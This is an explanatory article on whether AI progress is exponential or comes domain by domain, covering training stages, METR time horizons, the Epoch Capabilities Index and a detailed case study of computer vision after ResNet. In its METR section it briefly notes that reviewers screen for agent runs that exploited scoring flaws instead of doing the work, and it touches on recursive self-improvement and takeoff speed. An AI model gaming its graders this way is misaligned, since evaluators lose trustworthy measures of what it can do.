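# Is AI progress exponential, or a series of gains in separate domains?

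## The two accounts of AI progress and the terms they need

AI progress is the improvement in what artificial intelligence systems can do from one generation to the next. In the 2020s the phrase has mostly referred to progress in large language models, programs such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which write text and computer code and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. These models have improved fast, and observers explain the improvement in two ways.

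On the exponential account, the general capability of AI multiplies by a constant factor in each equal stretch of time, or grows faster still. On the domain-by-domain account, the backbone (the large pretrained network that many applications share) is levelling off, and the visible progress comes from developers training it further for one kind of work after another. Proponents of this second account compare it to computer vision after 2015, when, they argue, the image network ResNet became a common backbone and progress moved to the systems that engineers built on top of it for separate tasks. Which account is right matters for predicting takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI would go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it.

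### How developers make a language model

Training begins with pre-training, the broadest stage, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to the fourth. They take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every token in a test text, and average the results. This average is called the pre-training loss, or log-perplexity. A probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the average and a probability of 0.05 contributes 3.0, so a lower loss means better prediction. This stage produces the base model, the foundation of language AI, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but only continues text.

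Post-training covers all later training. Developers usually start with worked examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful and honest assistant among the things models learn this way.

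Reinforcement learning needs a score, and some work is much easier to score than other work. A verifiable task is one whose result a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests or calculating a sum. Choosing a new research direction has no such test, and the value of the choice may stay unclear for years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives this difference as the reason reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics in particular.

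This kind of training produced reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering and can use more computation on harder problems. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. An agent is a model inside a harness, which is software that lets the model run code, open files or browse the web, see the results and try again until it finishes the job. A downstream task is any specific job, such as programming, that a system does on top of a backbone.

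According to Raschka, pre-training supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), attributes more to the base model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he describes the many later techniques as mostly ways of "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from pre-training.

### Benchmarks and saturation

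A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. It is saturated once the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure improvement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, says this usually takes one to three years. Saturation can mislead anyone who judges growth from a chart, because a score that cannot pass 100% has to flatten eventually, even if the models' underlying ability keeps improving.

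Researchers therefore rely on two measures with no fixed upper limit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI estimates jointly from results on many benchmarks. The time horizon, devised at the non-profit evaluator METR, is the task length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts, where length is the time a skilled human needs to complete the task.

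### Four shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, stays constant. In superexponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. The extreme case is a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity on a finite date. Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve that starts exponentially, passes an inflection point where the yearly gain is largest, and levels off at a ceiling.

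The numbers below are invented. All four quantities start at 1 and reach about 2 after a year. The linear one gains 1 each year, and the exponential one doubles each year. The superexponential one grows by a factor of 2 in the first year, 2.2 in the second, 2.4 in the third and so on. The logistic one has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Superexponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
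| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 10.6 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 27.5 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 231 | 39.3 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 2,509 | 72.1 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 34,327 | 91.2 |

In year 3 of the table, the logistic value is only 7% below the exponential one. Ordinary measurement error would hide that gap, so someone with data only up to that year could hardly tell the two curves apart. A logistic quantity *y* with ceiling *K* grows at the rate *r·y·(1 − y/K)*. While *y* is a small fraction of *K*, the term in brackets is close to 1, so growth is nearly exponential. The term slows growth substantially only as *y* approaches *K*. In the table, the inflection point falls at a value of 50, between years 6 and 7, and by year 10 the exponential value is eleven times the logistic one.

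### The accounts in full

The exponential account takes its main measure, the time horizon, from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a collection of mostly software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026 about an update to METR's estimates, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling roughly every three and a half months, which is the basis for the "or faster" in the account.

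Some writers treat that trend as a law for AI in general. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts a seven-month doubling time into systems "over three times more capable each year" and extrapolates to models about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. This assumes that a system that can do tasks three times as long is three times as capable, which is a large assumption. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, is more careful about single data points and recommends watching the slope. It describes reasoning models as a hard-to-foresee advance that steepened an existing trend, and adds that another such advance could steepen it again. This treatment of breakthroughs is typical of the exponential account.

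The domain-by-domain account grew out of doubts about pre-training. At the start of 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described growing evidence that pre-training might be "hitting a wall" and that the major companies were turning to reasoning instead. The doubts have lasted, and in November 2026 Stanford's long-running study of AI concluded that scaling is running into limits, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026).

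In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) model a system's capability as the product of two logistic curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They hypothesize that base models improved exponentially until about 2023, then levelled off because further scaling cost too much, and that reasoning training sustained the growth from there. Under this hypothesis, reasoning will also level off, and so will overall capability unless another breakthrough of similar size follows. They offer this as an alternative interpretation of METR's data and grant that continued exponential growth is also plausible.

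Their model does not include separate domains. The claim that gains come in separate domains rests on how reinforcement learning works and on where gains have appeared. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), progress accelerated on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and where companies had focused their training. The fourth measure, an index from the benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained for such conditions, but adds that the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break with confidence.

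### Three separate questions

Each account combines answers to three questions, though answering one does not settle the others: what shape the curve of progress has, whether the gains come from the base model or from later training, and how widely the gains spread across domains.

Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on the measure. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen linearly since the first reasoning models, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Over the same period, time horizons grew exponentially across the same models.

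Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3, had about the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. This comparison doesn't show whether the overall trend is changing. The source of gains can also change over time. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning, and that its base models then began to improve again.

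The two sources are also hard to separate. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) points out that a lower loss does not always bring better results on downstream tasks. Choices in pre-training also affect how much later training can add. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports experiments that varied one pre-training setting, a penalty on large weights. Base models with a stronger penalty adapted better in later training. The size of some apparent post-training gains may therefore be due to the base model.

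The breadth of progress is a separate question. Post-training could have broad effects if a model that learns to check its steps in mathematics also checks them in legal work. An exponential trend could also be real but limited to software.

A series of S-curves can add up to exponential growth, and this combination causes the most confusion. Suppose each new training technique multiplies capability by ten over two years and then gives nothing more, and a new technique arrives whenever the last one runs out. From a starting level of 1, capability reaches 10 after two years, 100 after four and 1,000 after six. It grows exponentially even though the gains from each technique level off. If no fourth technique arrives, capability stays at 1,000.

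Ge and colleagues prove a more general version for *k* logistic curves that multiply together, with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, all the curves are rising and the product grows like *e* to the power *kx*, where *x* is time. Each curve that levels off then lowers the growth rate by about one unit. With five curves, the rate falls from 5 to 4 to 3 and so on, and the product flattens after the last curve levels off. Growth from a fixed set of techniques can therefore look exponential when it is already slowing. The rate stays steady only if new techniques keep coming, and past data cannot guarantee that they will.

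Positions between the two accounts are common. *METR Time Horizons*, the forum post that reported tenfold growth a year, also forecast a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A company can raise that share much faster than its whole computing budget only while the share is small.

### What each account predicts

The domain-by-domain account predicts that base models will plateau. Each additional dollar spent on pre-training should reduce loss by less, and a new base model should add little until developers train it further. The exponential account fits most naturally with base models that keep improving, but it could still hold if they stopped improving for a while, provided that something else kept total capability on trend.

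The two accounts' predictions differ more in domains without automatic checks. If progress comes from growth in general capability, legal argument, management and the choice of research questions should improve along with programming, perhaps after a lag. If it comes from targeted training, each of these fields should trail programming until someone finds a way to grade work in it.

The exponential account points towards a fast takeoff, because AI that improves at everything also improves at AI research, which could shorten the next doubling. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this feedback loop has already begun. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The domain-by-domain account points towards a gradual takeoff, because every field needs its own tasks and graders and people must supply what the models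 lack. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects a human bottleneck even where AI can do every task that anyone can specify, because the work that connects the tasks is essential but hard to formalise.

Neither link necessarily holds. AI's help with AI research may only offset the rising difficulty of further advances, which would keep the doubling time constant. The doubling time shrinks only if the help grows faster than the difficulty. Narrow gains could still produce a fast takeoff if they came in software engineering, which makes up much of AI research and produces work that computers can check. A model that excelled at little else might still speed up the work on its successor.

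## Computer vision after ResNet

Computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images, is the main precedent for the domain-by-domain account. According to that account, researchers more or less finished the backbone in 2015, and later progress came from the systems they built on top of it. Published results allow a fairly direct check of this, because vision researchers have run the same tests for over a decade and have often kept one part of a system fixed while changing another.

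### The residual block

An image network passes a picture through a stack of layers, each transforming the previous layer's output. By 2015 the leading networks had sixteen to thirty layers, and adding more had begun to make results worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained two ordinary networks on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The 34-layer network mislabelled 28.5% of the test images, compared with 27.9% for the 18-layer network. The deeper network also did worse on its own training images, so overfitting (memorising the training images at the expense of accuracy on new ones) could not be the cause.

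This was puzzling, because a 34-layer network can always do at least as well as an 18-layer one by copying its 18 layers and having the other 16 pass their input on unchanged. Training failed to find this solution or any equally good one.

He and colleagues changed what the layers had to learn. Suppose a few layers should ideally compute some function *H(x)* of their input *x*. In a residual block, they learn only the difference between the ideal output and the input, *F(x) = H(x) − x*, and a shortcut connection adds the input back at the end:

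*output = F(x) + x*

If a block works best by leaving its input unchanged, training only has to push *F* towards zero. That is much easier than getting several nonlinear layers to reproduce their input exactly. The shortcut needs no extra parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and almost no extra computation. It helped mainly where depth had been the problem. The 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, while the 18-layer network's error stayed at 27.9%.

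The same approach worked for networks of 50, 101 and 152 layers, known as ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. ResNet-152 was eight times as deep as VGG, a leading network from the year before, but needed less computation. On a smaller set of images, however, a network with 1,202 layers trained without difficulty but had a higher test error rate than one with 110 layers (7.9% against 6.4%). Kaiming He and his colleagues attributed this to overfitting.

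The ResNet entry, which combined the predictions of six networks, won the 2015 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%, meaning that the correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 3.57% of images. ResNet also won the detection contest on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes in which a system has to name each object and draw a box around it. The COCO score, average precision (AP), runs from 0 to 100. It is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms, and it is averaged over ten standards for how closely a predicted box must overlap the true one.

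In 2015, the year ResNet was introduced, Kaiming He and colleagues replaced the VGG backbone of an existing detector, Faster R-CNN, with ResNet-101. The COCO score rose from 21.2 to 27.2, and because nothing else in the detector changed, the backbone accounts for all six points. They then kept the same backbone and improved the rest of the detector, for instance by refining each box a second time and examining the image at several sizes. These changes raised the score to 32.5, a gain of 5.3 points, nearly as much as the new backbone had added.

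### How engineers build a detector on a backbone

A network trained on ImageNet outputs one label for a whole picture. To turn it into a detector, engineers remove the final layer. The remaining layers convert an image into a coarse grid of features, which are numbers that describe what each region contains. Engineers then add a head, a set of new layers that turns features into the output the task requires, and train the combined system on images with marked objects.

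In Faster R-CNN, the backbone processes the image once to produce a grid of features, and a small network proposes 300 boxes that may contain an object. For each box, the detector cuts out the matching part of the grid and runs it through a few more layers. One output classifies the object and another adjusts the box. Several boxes often cover the same object, so a separate step has to remove duplicates.

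*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced DETR, a detector that doesn't need a separate clean-up step to remove duplicate boxes. Its head is a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. The head has a fixed number of slots and fills each with a labelled box or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one slot, so the head learns not to report the same object twice. Of DETR's 41.3 million parameters, 23.5 million are in the ResNet-50 backbone and the rest are in the head.

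Segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object or a type of background, follows the same pattern, with a head that produces a map instead of boxes. "End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers", the DETR paper, adds segmentation by training a small extension on top of a finished detector.

### ImageNet accuracy from 2012 to now

The best-known jump in computer vision came three years before ResNet. In the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests, every team mislabelled at least 25% of the images. In 2012 a network called AlexNet mislabelled only 16.4%. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, this improvement equalled three years of earlier progress when measured by the error rate, four by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal. All three estimates are rough because only two earlier contests define the trend, but they show that the size of a breakthrough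 depends on the scale used to measure it.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) records that by 2015 a single ResNet had a top-5 error of 4.5%, slightly below the 5.1% of a trained human annotator. Top-5 error had little room left to fall, and researchers now usually compare top-1 accuracy, which allows one guess.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) list the top-1 accuracy of many networks on the original ImageNet labels and on new labels they collected for the same test images. The table adds the negative natural logarithm of the error rate. On this scale, halving the error rate adds 0.69, whether it falls from 40% to 20% or from 4% to 2%, and the values have no upper limit as accuracy approaches 100%.

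| Network | Year | Accuracy, original labels | −ln(error) | Accuracy, new labels | −ln(error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 56.4% | 0.83 | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 71.6% | 1.26 | 79.0% | 1.56 |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 78.2% | 1.53 | 84.8% | 1.88 |
| ResNeXt-101, with extra data | 2018 | 85.4% | 1.92 | 89.1% | 2.22 |
| Noisy Student | 2019 | 88.4% | 2.15 | 90.6% | 2.36 |

On the original labels, accuracy rose by 7.3 points a year from 2012 to 2015 and by 2.5 points a year from 2015 to 2019, an apparent slowdown of 65%. Error halved in the three years before ResNet and almost halved again in the four years after it, so on the logarithmic scale the yearly gain fell from 0.23 to 0.16, a slowdown of 32%. The ceiling at 100% therefore accounts for about half of the apparent flattening in those years.

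Label errors complicate this, and nobody knows exactly how many there are. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) counted 6% of the ImageNet test labels as wrong, but estimated that the true figure, including errors its method had missed, was closer to 20%. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough revision so far, found about 12% of the labels wrong. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, although ImageNet accepts only one answer, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

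Bad labels can hide progress, since a perfect network would lose points for correct answers, but they can also exaggerate it. Beyer and colleagues cite pictures labelled "desktop computer", which usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A network that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official one about 30% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time, so it had learned which object ImageNet's labelling process tended to favour. Among the weaker half of the networks that Beyer and colleagues tested, a gain of one point on the original labels went with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half.

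Correcting the labels therefore makes the slowdown after ResNet look worse. On the new labels, the yearly gain on the logarithmic scale fell 60%, from 0.30 to 0.12. But the new labels are also limited, because human reviewers judged many of the best networks' remaining "mistakes" to be correct.

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original procedure to collect 10,000 new test images. All the networks did worse on them, mostly by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking hardly changed, and the results fell close to a straight line:

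*new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2*

Each point gained on the original ImageNet test came with a gain of 1.11 points on the new one, so the progress from a decade of tuning on the same images carried over to new images. This is compatible with the weaker link that Beyer and colleagues found between scores on the original labels and scores on corrected ones. Recht and colleagues changed the images but kept the labelling procedure, so a network that had learned the procedure's quirks would still benefit from them. Their best network also reached only 83% on the original test, and the weaker link appears mostly above that level.

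ImageNet accuracy has improved more slowly since 2019 on any scale. Volkov and colleagues tested ten models on the 48,114 images that contain a valid class. On the original labels, EfficientNet-L2, the network behind Noisy Student, scored 89.8%. EVA-02, a network published in 2024, scored highest, at 91.3%. The difference is 0.16 on the logarithmic scale, about what the field gained in a single year between 2015 and 2019.

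Disputed labels explain part of the plateau in ImageNet accuracy. The accuracies that Volkov and colleagues report imply that about two-thirds of EVA-02's errors fall on the 9% of images where their annotators rejected the original label. On images with one class of object and an undisputed label, the error rate fell from 4.0% for EfficientNet-L2 to 3.1% for EVA-02, a reduction of nearly a quarter, compared with 9% across all images. Even a quarter is modest for five years, so the plateau is real, but it began around 2020 rather than with ResNet.

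### The same backbone with better detectors

Object detection provides the strongest evidence of gains that don't come from a better backbone, because researchers have kept publishing results with ResNet-50 long after better backbones became available. Some of these gains didn't require a new design. A standard implementation of Faster R-CNN on ResNet-50 scored 40.2 on COCO. For a fair comparison with DETR, "End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers" reports training the same model for longer, varying the training images more and changing how it scored its boxes. This raised its score to 42.0, the same as the first DETR.

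Later detectors improved on the idea. *Deformable DETR* (2020) reports 46.2 for a version that first proposes boxes and then refines them. *DINO* (2022) reached 51.3, partly because its training included slightly misplaced boxes that it had to reject. (DINOv3, a backbone discussed below, is unrelated.) Most of its improvements were small. In one series of experiments, three new techniques added 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 points. *Relation DETR* (2024) added information about the relative positions of boxes and reached 52.1.

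These gains also levelled off. The best ResNet-50 scores here rose by about five points between 2020 and 2022, and by less than one point over the next two years. *RT-DETRv2* (2024) lists a higher score of 53.4 for a detector on ResNet-50, but its comparison does not specify which variant of the network the detector used or how it was pre-trained, so 52.1 is the safer end point.

A comparison is cleanest when training length is also fixed. The first three rows below all use 12 epochs (passes through the training images). Swin-L is a larger transformer backbone, pre-trained on about 14 million images instead of 1.28 million.

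| Detector | Backbone | COCO score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 37.9 | |
| Relation-DETR | ResNet-50 | 51.7 | +13.8 |
| Relation-DETR | Swin-L | 57.8 | +6.1 |
| DINO, with extra detection data | Swin-L | 63.1 | +5.3 |
| Co-DETR | ViT-L | 66.0 | +2.9 |

The last score comes from *DETRs with Collaborative Hybrid Assignments Training* (2022), which used a different set of test images, so the final step is only approximate. Better detectors on an unchanged backbone supplied 13.8 of the 28 points, about half. The share rises to about two-thirds with the fourth row included, where the developers first trained the detector on Objects365, another collection of images with marked objects. That extra training improved detection specifically, so it resembles a language model's post-training more than its pre-training.

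Starting from the 37.9 in the first row probably understates what detector design achieved, because researchers had already improved the detector a great deal by then. Faster R-CNN on ResNet-101 scored 27.2 in 2015, but *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* reports 42.0 for the same combination. The newer version was trained on about 50% more images and used features at several scales.

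The table is also evidence that backbones kept improving after ResNet. *Relation DETR* includes results for five detectors with both ResNet-50 and Swin-L, and each scored between 6.1 and 7.2 points higher with Swin-L. Replacing VGG with ResNet-101 had added 6.0 points in 2015. The later gain was no smaller, but it required a much larger network and more than ten times as many images.

### The same network with a better training recipe

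Researchers can also keep an image classifier's design fixed and change only how they train it. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou did this for ResNet-50 in *ResNet strikes back* (2021). The original training procedure gave an ImageNet accuracy of 75.3%, and a widely used version in the PyTorch software library gave 76.1%. Their best procedure reached 80.4% without extra training images.

Wightman and colleagues trained the network for 600 epochs instead of 90, which took 110 hours on four graphics processors. They also altered the training images more heavily, for example by blending two pictures into one. They trained the network to recognise both objects in the blend, whereas the usual method treats the two labels as competing answers. Chance played little part in the accuracy gain. When they trained a version with half as many epochs 100 times from different random starting points, accuracy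 typically varied by only 0.1 points.

The new recipe added 4.3 points to the PyTorch baseline. Noisy Student scores 12.3 points above the same baseline, so better training of an old design accounts for about a third of that gain. The rest required larger networks or more data. The share is almost the same on the corrected labels of Beyer and colleagues.

Wightman and colleagues improved the backbone's pre-training, which changed its learned weights but not its design. A detector builds on those weights, so this result should not be read as progress on top of a finished backbone. Anyone who says that the backbone stood still after 2015 therefore has to specify whether they mean its design or its weights.

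### Whether better backbones helped other tasks

A higher ImageNet score matters to the rest of the field only if the network is also more useful for other tasks. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared 16 networks on 12 other classification datasets. When they froze each network and trained only a new final layer, ImageNet accuracy correlated with accuracy on the other datasets at 0.99. When they trained the whole network further, the correlation was 0.96.

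Both figures have exceptions. On two small datasets that required fine distinctions between similar classes, pre-training on ImageNet hardly helped. Several common forms of regularisation, techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training images, raised ImageNet accuracy slightly but made the frozen features much less useful for other tasks. The recipe of Wightman and colleagues uses a lot of regularisation, so some of its accuracy gain may not carry over to systems built on the network.

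The datasets may explain some of the strong correlation. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, point out that researchers had often gathered test images from the web to compare models, much as ImageNet's creators had. They chose six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras or classifying satellite images, and tested networks whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 57% to 83%. On several datasets, networks with higher ImageNet scores did not reliably do better, and for some tasks varying the training images helped when a better network design did not.

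Kornblith took part in both studies, which together suggest that progress in backbones carries over well to similar tasks and unevenly to distant ones. The choice of backbone still mattered eight years after ResNet appeared in 2015. *Battle of the Backbones* (2023) compared publicly available networks on tasks from medical images to object detection and image search, and describes significant differences in performance among the many pre-trained models available.

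### Backbones after ResNet

Three developments since 2015 changed the backbone. One was the vision transformer (ViT), which researchers created around 2020 by adapting the transformer to images. It did best when trained on very large collections of labelled images, such as Google's private set of 300 million. Developers later scaled the design to 22 billion parameters.

In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions instead of fixed labels, so a user could describe a new category in words and have the network recognise it without training a new head. This removed part of the work that engineers had repeated for every classification task. SigLIP 2, a later model of the same type, scored up to 89.0% on the corrected ImageNet labels of Volkov and colleagues, about two points behind EVA-02.

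Self-supervised networks, which learn from images alone, caught up later. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained one with 7 billion parameters, about 300 times as many as ResNet-50. They found that self-supervised networks had now also reached the "Imagenet accuracy plateau of recent years". In the tests by Volkov and colleagues, DINOv3 scored 86.5% on the original ImageNet labels, below EfficientNet-L2 from 2019.

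On tasks that depend on individual parts of an image, however, such as segmentation and depth estimation, DINOv3 clearly outperformed earlier general-purpose backbones. It did so only after Siméoni and colleagues had solved a problem that ImageNet accuracy, which scores whole images, does not reveal. In large networks, long training improved the understanding of whole images but degraded the features for individual regions. To fix this, the team added a training stage that keeps the similarities between regions close to those in an earlier, cleaner version of the network.

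DINOv3 also reached 66.1 on COCO with a frozen backbone, meaning that its developers trained a detector on top without changing the backbone. This was only 0.1 above Co-DETR's earlier score, so detection on COCO may be approaching a plateau too. The advance was that a detector built on one unmodified network could now match those whose developers had adjusted the backbone for detection. By 2025, the backbone was doing more of the work that had previously required training for each task.

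### What the comparison with language models gets right and wrong

The comparison between ResNet and the base models of language AI is an informal argument with no clear originator. The history of computer vision cannot show whether language base models have levelled off, which is a separate empirical question.

The precedent supports part of the argument. Detection on COCO improved by almost 14 points with the same backbone and training length, so rapid progress on a task is poor evidence that the backbone is improving. The gains came from many separate ideas and shrank as researchers used up those ideas. Ge and colleagues assume a similar pattern when they model reasoning training as a second S-curve on top of the base model.

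But backbones kept improving after 2015. ImageNet error nearly halved in the four years after ResNet, and better backbones continued to raise detectors' scores by six or seven points. Even when ImageNet accuracy flattened, backbones still improved in ways that it could not measure. A plateau on one measure of a base language model, even a widely trusted measure, would therefore be weak evidence that the model had stopped becoming more useful.

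The larger difference from language models is that gains in different vision tasks stayed in different systems. Engineers typically built a separate head for each task. DINO's method of rejecting misplaced boxes made it a better detector but did nothing for a network that classified satellite images, and the next team to download ResNet-50 got the same backbone as before. A language model produces text for every task, and developers train it for programming, mathematics and conversation in the same set of parameters. What it learns in one domain is available in the others, where it may help, do nothing or interfere.

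Volkov and colleagues measured a small case of this when they tested GPT-5.4, a general language model that accepts images, against EfficientNetV2, a conventional image classifier. On pictures with a single class of object, GPT-5.4 got 77.9% correct and EfficientNetV2 got 88.8%. On the 284 of those pictures in which recognising the object required reading some text, GPT-5.4 did better, with 87.3% correct against 82.0%. Networks trained to match images with captions did better still, at 95% to 96%. GPT-5.4 was worse at classifying images overall, but it could apply an ability from another domain, reading, that the classifier's training had never required.

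## How AI capability is measured, and how the scale sets the shape of the curve

The slowdown in ImageNet accuracy after ResNet looked only half as large on a logarithmic scale as in percentage points. The choice of scale matters even more for language models. They do so many kinds of work that no single error rate describes them, so researchers must construct a scale before they can draw a curve. Two widely used scales, METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's ECI, use almost the same equation, yet recent progress looks exponential on the first and linear on the second.

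### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score. In the examples from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), picking out the shell script from a list of four files takes a person three seconds, writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The original collection had 170 tasks. The current one has 228, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

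METR then times skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, whom it pays to do the tasks. They get the same instructions as the AI. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For two times, that is the square root of their product, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no usable human time, an expert estimates one.

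Next, an AI agent attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

*p = σ(β(log h − log t))*

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time for the task. METR estimates *h* and *β* separately for each model, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The logistic function *σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)* turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 0.5, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the number of successes per failure:

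*p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β*

In the invented results below, three successive models each have a *β* of 1, so quadrupling the length of a task divides the odds of success by four.

| Human time | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| 16 minutes | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| 64 minutes | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 256 minutes | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| 1,024 minutes | 2% | 6% | 20% |
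| Average score | 31.5% | 50% | 68.5% |
| 50% horizon | 16 minutes | 64 minutes | 256 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 4 minutes | 16 minutes | 64 minutes |

Model B passes half of the 64-minute tasks, so its 50% horizon is 64 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, which it reaches on tasks a quarter as long. For a 50% horizon *h*, the 80% horizon is *h·(1/4)^(1/β)*. If *β* were 0.8, the 80% horizon would be 5.7 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

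A time horizon describes how long a task takes a person, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

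The 80% horizon is not a separate measurement, because a single *β* describes both ends of the curve. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR (2026) points out that getting better at very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

A model's 50% horizon can also fall when its results improve. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) took the data for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

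### How Epoch AI calculates the ECI

Benchmarks saturate too quickly for any one of them to compare models released several years apart. In Epoch AI's data, Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, scores 17% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-5 scores 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. The two models share no test here, but GPT-4 took both, scoring 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-4's scores show how much harder the competition problems are, which makes it possible to compare the other two models.

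The ECI does this for 41 benchmarks at once. Its formula is:

*score = σ(α(C − D))*

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of capability. Epoch AI estimates all of these numbers together, looking for the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores.

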